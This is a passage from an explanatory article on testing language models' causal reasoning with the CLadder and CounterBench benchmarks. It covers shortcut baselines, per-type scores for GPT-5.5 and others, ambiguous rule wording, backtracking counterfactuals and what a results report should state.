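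Two changes would make the deletion test more informative. A tester could add "cannot tell" as an answer, so that a model can indicate that the question lacks necessary information. The tester could also change a number instead of deleting it, so that the correct answer flips but the question remains solvable.

### Delete one word at a time

Deleting words one at a time can show whether an answer depends on something trivial. Clarke and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 on questions about marginal distributions. They ran each original question 100 times, then another 100 times for each word or word fragment they removed.

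Small changes in wording had erratic effects on GPT-5.2's accuracy. It answered one question correctly every time, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about 0%. On an almost identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time, and removing any one of several words raised this to nearly 100%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model was exploiting superficial patterns.

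The 8% also suggests which reasoning setting they used. GPT-5.2 gets 99.1% of marginal questions right with medium reasoning and 74.9% with reasoning off. If the average is 99.1%, at most about 1% of questions can have accuracy as low as 8%. The experiment therefore probably used GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, in which case it reveals little about the scores above 90% that reasoning models achieve. Clarke and colleagues don't specify a reasoning setting when they discuss the larger deletions either. Anyone repeating these checks should use the same reasoning setting that produced the score they are checking.

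### Try a second test

A model that can follow causal rules in one test should be able to follow similar rules in another. On CounterBench, however, all seven OpenAI models that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, this was 29 to 44 points below their CLadder scores. The open models did better after training on 4,000 CLadder questions:

| Solver | CounterBench before training on CLadder | After training on CLadder |
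|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 50.4% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 68.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 50.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.5% | 59.2% |
| Random forest | – | 79.1% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that high performance on CLadder does not generalise, but the table complicates their explanation. Learning from CLadder raised the open models' CounterBench scores by 9 to 21 points. If the same kind of learning explained GPT-5.5's CLadder score, its CounterBench score should have risen too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the leading models do not seem to use the same transferable features as the random forest or the fine-tuned models.

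The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench but only 48.6% on deterministic counterfactuals, the CLadder questions most like CounterBench's. This gap suggests that CounterBench has surface patterns of its own.

In the five templates that Chen, Singh and colleagues print for CounterBench, the rules contain only "causes" and "together cause", and removing X always removes the outcome. For the answer to be "yes", the rules will usually need an "or" or a "not", so a tester could check whether counting those two words is enough to predict the answers.

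### Whether the models use the shortcuts

Clarke and colleagues think the best models most likely exploit superficial patterns they learned from CLadder data. Their random forest shows that a solver can score 86.8% this way. Comparing its scores with GPT-5.5's on each type of question helps to show whether GPT-5.5 also relies on such patterns.

| Type | Random forest | GPT-5.5, medium reasoning |
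|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% |
| Effect of treatment on the treated | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| Marginal distribution | 93.8% | 98.9% |
| Explaining away | 92.2% | 98.3% |
| Correlation | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Natural indirect effect | 81.5% | 93.3% |
| Natural direct effect | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Backdoor adjustment | 62.2% | 92.4% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% |

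The last row is the best evidence against the shortcut explanation. The random forest does no better than guessing on deterministic counterfactuals. A second version, which used numerical summaries of the text from BERT, an older language model, scored 51.7%. GPT-5.5 scores 94.0%, so it must be using something that neither classifier could find. It is most likely applying the stated rule. Deterministic counterfactuals account for more than half of GPT-5.5's overall lead. On the other nine types combined, the random forest scores about 91% and GPT-5.5 about 95%.

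Errors on the question types with the simplest shortcuts also count against the explanation, because a model that had absorbed the generator's patterns should do best on those types. Comparing the first two numbers gives the right answer to nearly every question about the effect of treatment on the treated, but GPT-5.5 misses 11% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning misses 30% of the collider bias questions, although a single word determines their answers.

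GPT-5.5 also does much worse on deterministic counterfactuals with reasoning off, scoring 70.1%. This suggests that it may be applying a rule step by step when reasoning is on, since recognising a familiar pattern in the wording would require little extra working.

Deterministic counterfactuals are short logic exercises that often require no abduction. Success on them does not show that GPT-5.5 handles confounding or mediation properly, and it may use different methods for different questions. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scores below the random forest overall, and shortcuts could explain many of its correct answers.

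A more direct test would use questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried something similar. They compared language models' accuracy on the questions that their classifiers had predicted correctly with accuracy on the rest. Across the benchmarks, they found moderate evidence that models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the predictable questions, though they point out that those questions might also have been easier for other reasons. In CLadder, the random forest misses only about 12 of the 1,200 questions about the effect of treatment on the treated, so a tester would have to write more questions on which the shortcut fails, using reversals like the one in the drug example.

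### What a score of 50% means

A low score needs the same scrutiny as a high one. A model can score about 50% on CounterBench by guessing or by always giving the same answer. Reporting accuracy separately for the "yes" and "no" questions would distinguish these two failures.

Some of the original results are below chance. Without special instructions, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 28.4% of the basic questions and 24.0% of the conditional ones correctly. Either it often misread the questions in the same way, or many of its replies were unusable. Chen, Singh and colleagues classify replies as "Yes", "No" or "Incomprehensible", and incomprehensible replies lower the score. An older model, Babbage-002, scored 9.8% with the CausalCoT prompt because most of its replies were incomprehensible.

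There are at least four possible explanations for the scores of GPT-5.5 and other strong models:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key or the scoring is faulty | Every untrained model scores about 50% | The random forest and the fine-tuned models score well above chance |
| Models have no room to work out the answer | GPT-4o rises from 52.8% to 89.4% with the CoIn prompt | GPT-5.5 scores 50.3% even with reasoning on |
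| Models cannot follow the rules | The low scores themselves | GPT-5.5 gets 94.0% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals |
| Models read the rules differently from the answer key | Worked examples and training on CLadder, which can both teach the intended reading, raise scores | The prompt rules out unmentioned causes |

If the WhatIfBench paper's much higher CounterBench score for GPT-5.5 is also right, the difference presumably comes from the prompt or the scoring, and the model can answer most of the questions.

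That makes the wording of the questions worth a closer look. CounterBench's rules are in ordinary English, and several of its phrases have more than one natural reading. The names in this table come from a demonstration question:

| Wording | Reading in the answer key | Another natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Blaf causes Trune" | Trune occurs exactly when Blaf does | Blaf is enough for Trune, but Trune might occur without it |
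| "Ziklo causes not Blaf" | Blaf occurs whenever Ziklo does not | Ziklo prevents Blaf, but Blaf still needs something to cause it |
| "Vork or Trune causes Sline" | Either one is enough for Sline | One of them causes Sline, but the speaker is not sure which |

The first row is about whether "causes" means "is necessary for". The word often implies this in everyday speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple analysis on which one event causes another if and only if the second would not have occurred without the first. CounterBench cannot use the word this way throughout, because if Vork and Trune are each enough for Sline, neither is necessary when both occur. The instruction to imagine a world without unmentioned factors settles most cases. For example, if Blaf is the only listed cause of Trune, Trune cannot occur without Blaf.

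The same instruction makes the second row more confusing. According to the published solution, if Ziklo had not occurred, Blaf would have occurred, followed by Trune, Sline and Frim. But the question lists nothing that produces Blaf, only something that prevents it. A reader who treats the world as self-contained could conclude that neither Blaf nor any of the later events would have occurred.

The two readings happen to give the same answer to this question, "no". The outcome, Lumbo, requires Trune without Frim, but Trune and Frim both occur on the first reading and neither occurs on the second. If the question had been about Frim, the first reading, which the answer key follows, would give "yes" and the second would give "no".

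A model that adopted the second reading would answer "no" too often. So would a model that assumed each event was necessary for the next, so that removing the first would remove everything after it. The published totals are consistent with GPT-5.5 answering "no" every time, but this is only a hypothesis because they do not show how often it answered "no".

The high human score is not enough reason to trust the test, because the two doctoral students had agreed beforehand on how to read the questions, and the models had no such preparation.

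A tester could test the hypothesis by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "Each event occurs exactly when the condition given for it is met, and an event that another event causes not to occur will occur in its absence." If GPT-5.5's score rose to near its CLadder level, the problem was the wording. If it stayed at 50%, the tester could add a comprehension check, as Wu and colleagues did for base 9, by asking "Ziklo causes not Blaf. There is no Ziklo. Is there Blaf?" A model that passed this check but still failed the full questions would have a problem with the inference.

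### Counterfactuals that revise their own causes

Even when the rules are clear, people can disagree about what to change when answering a counterfactual question. Suppose smoke trips a sensor and also brings the caretaker. One evening there is smoke, the sensor trips and the caretaker comes. Would the caretaker have come if the sensor had not tripped?

On Pearl's definition, the answer is yes. The solver forces the sensor to stay off and leaves its causes unchanged, so there is still smoke and the caretaker still comes. But someone might reason that the sensor always trips when there is smoke, so if it had not tripped, there would have been no smoke and the caretaker would have stayed away. This is called backtracking, because it revises the causes of the supposed change as well as its effects. People do sometimes reason this way, especially when nothing in the question suggests how the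 change came about.

Backtracking matters most when something earlier affects both the changed event and the outcome, as in CounterBench's backdoor questions. With the CausalCoT prompt, GPT-4o scored 60.5% on these and between 72.4% and 81.6% on the other types. DeepSeek-V3 had a similar gap. Backtracking would produce this pattern, but so would failing to infer the earlier event, or inferring it and then losing track of it.

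The published backdoor template cannot distinguish between these explanations. In it, the earlier event and X together cause the next event in the chain, so without X, neither that event nor the outcome occurs under either explanation. Replacing the template's "and" with "or" would distinguish between them, because the earlier event alone would then keep the chain going unless the solver had removed it too.

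A tester who wants Pearl's reading should describe how the change happens. "If somebody had disconnected the sensor" leaves the smoke in place, while "if the sensor had been silent" may lead the reader to wonder why it was silent. If the shorter wording matters to the test, a few questions with an "or" will show which reading the model uses, and the tester can then score the model against that reading as well.

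### What a report of results should state

Readers can run few of these checks on somebody else's scores unless the report includes the details. It should state:

- **The model and its setting.** Give the exact version, the date, the reasoning setting, the number of runs and the full prompt, including any limit on the length of the answer.
- **The source of the questions.** State whether the questions or their generator were public before the model's training data ended.
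- **What the solver has to infer.** State how many questions leave a background condition for abduction, and how many of those labelled "counterfactual" can be answered by applying a rule forwards.
- **Scores by question type.** Include the number of questions and the margin of error for each. Clarke and colleagues had only 74 questions about backdoor adjustment, so the random forest's 62.2% could be off by 11 points.
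- **The pattern of answers.** Report accuracy separately for questions whose answer is "yes" and "no", along with the number of unusable replies.
- **Simple baselines.** Give the scores of a program that always chooses the most common answer and of a classifier trained on surface features, and list the features.
- **Results on damaged questions.** State what the tester deleted, how many questions remained solvable, whether "cannot tell" was an option, and whether the reasoning setting matched the main test.
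- **The conventions.** Define "causes", "prevents" and "or", and state whether earlier events stay fixed. If people also took the test, describe the instructions and practice they had.
- **The grading.** If a language model graded the answers, report how often it agreed with people.
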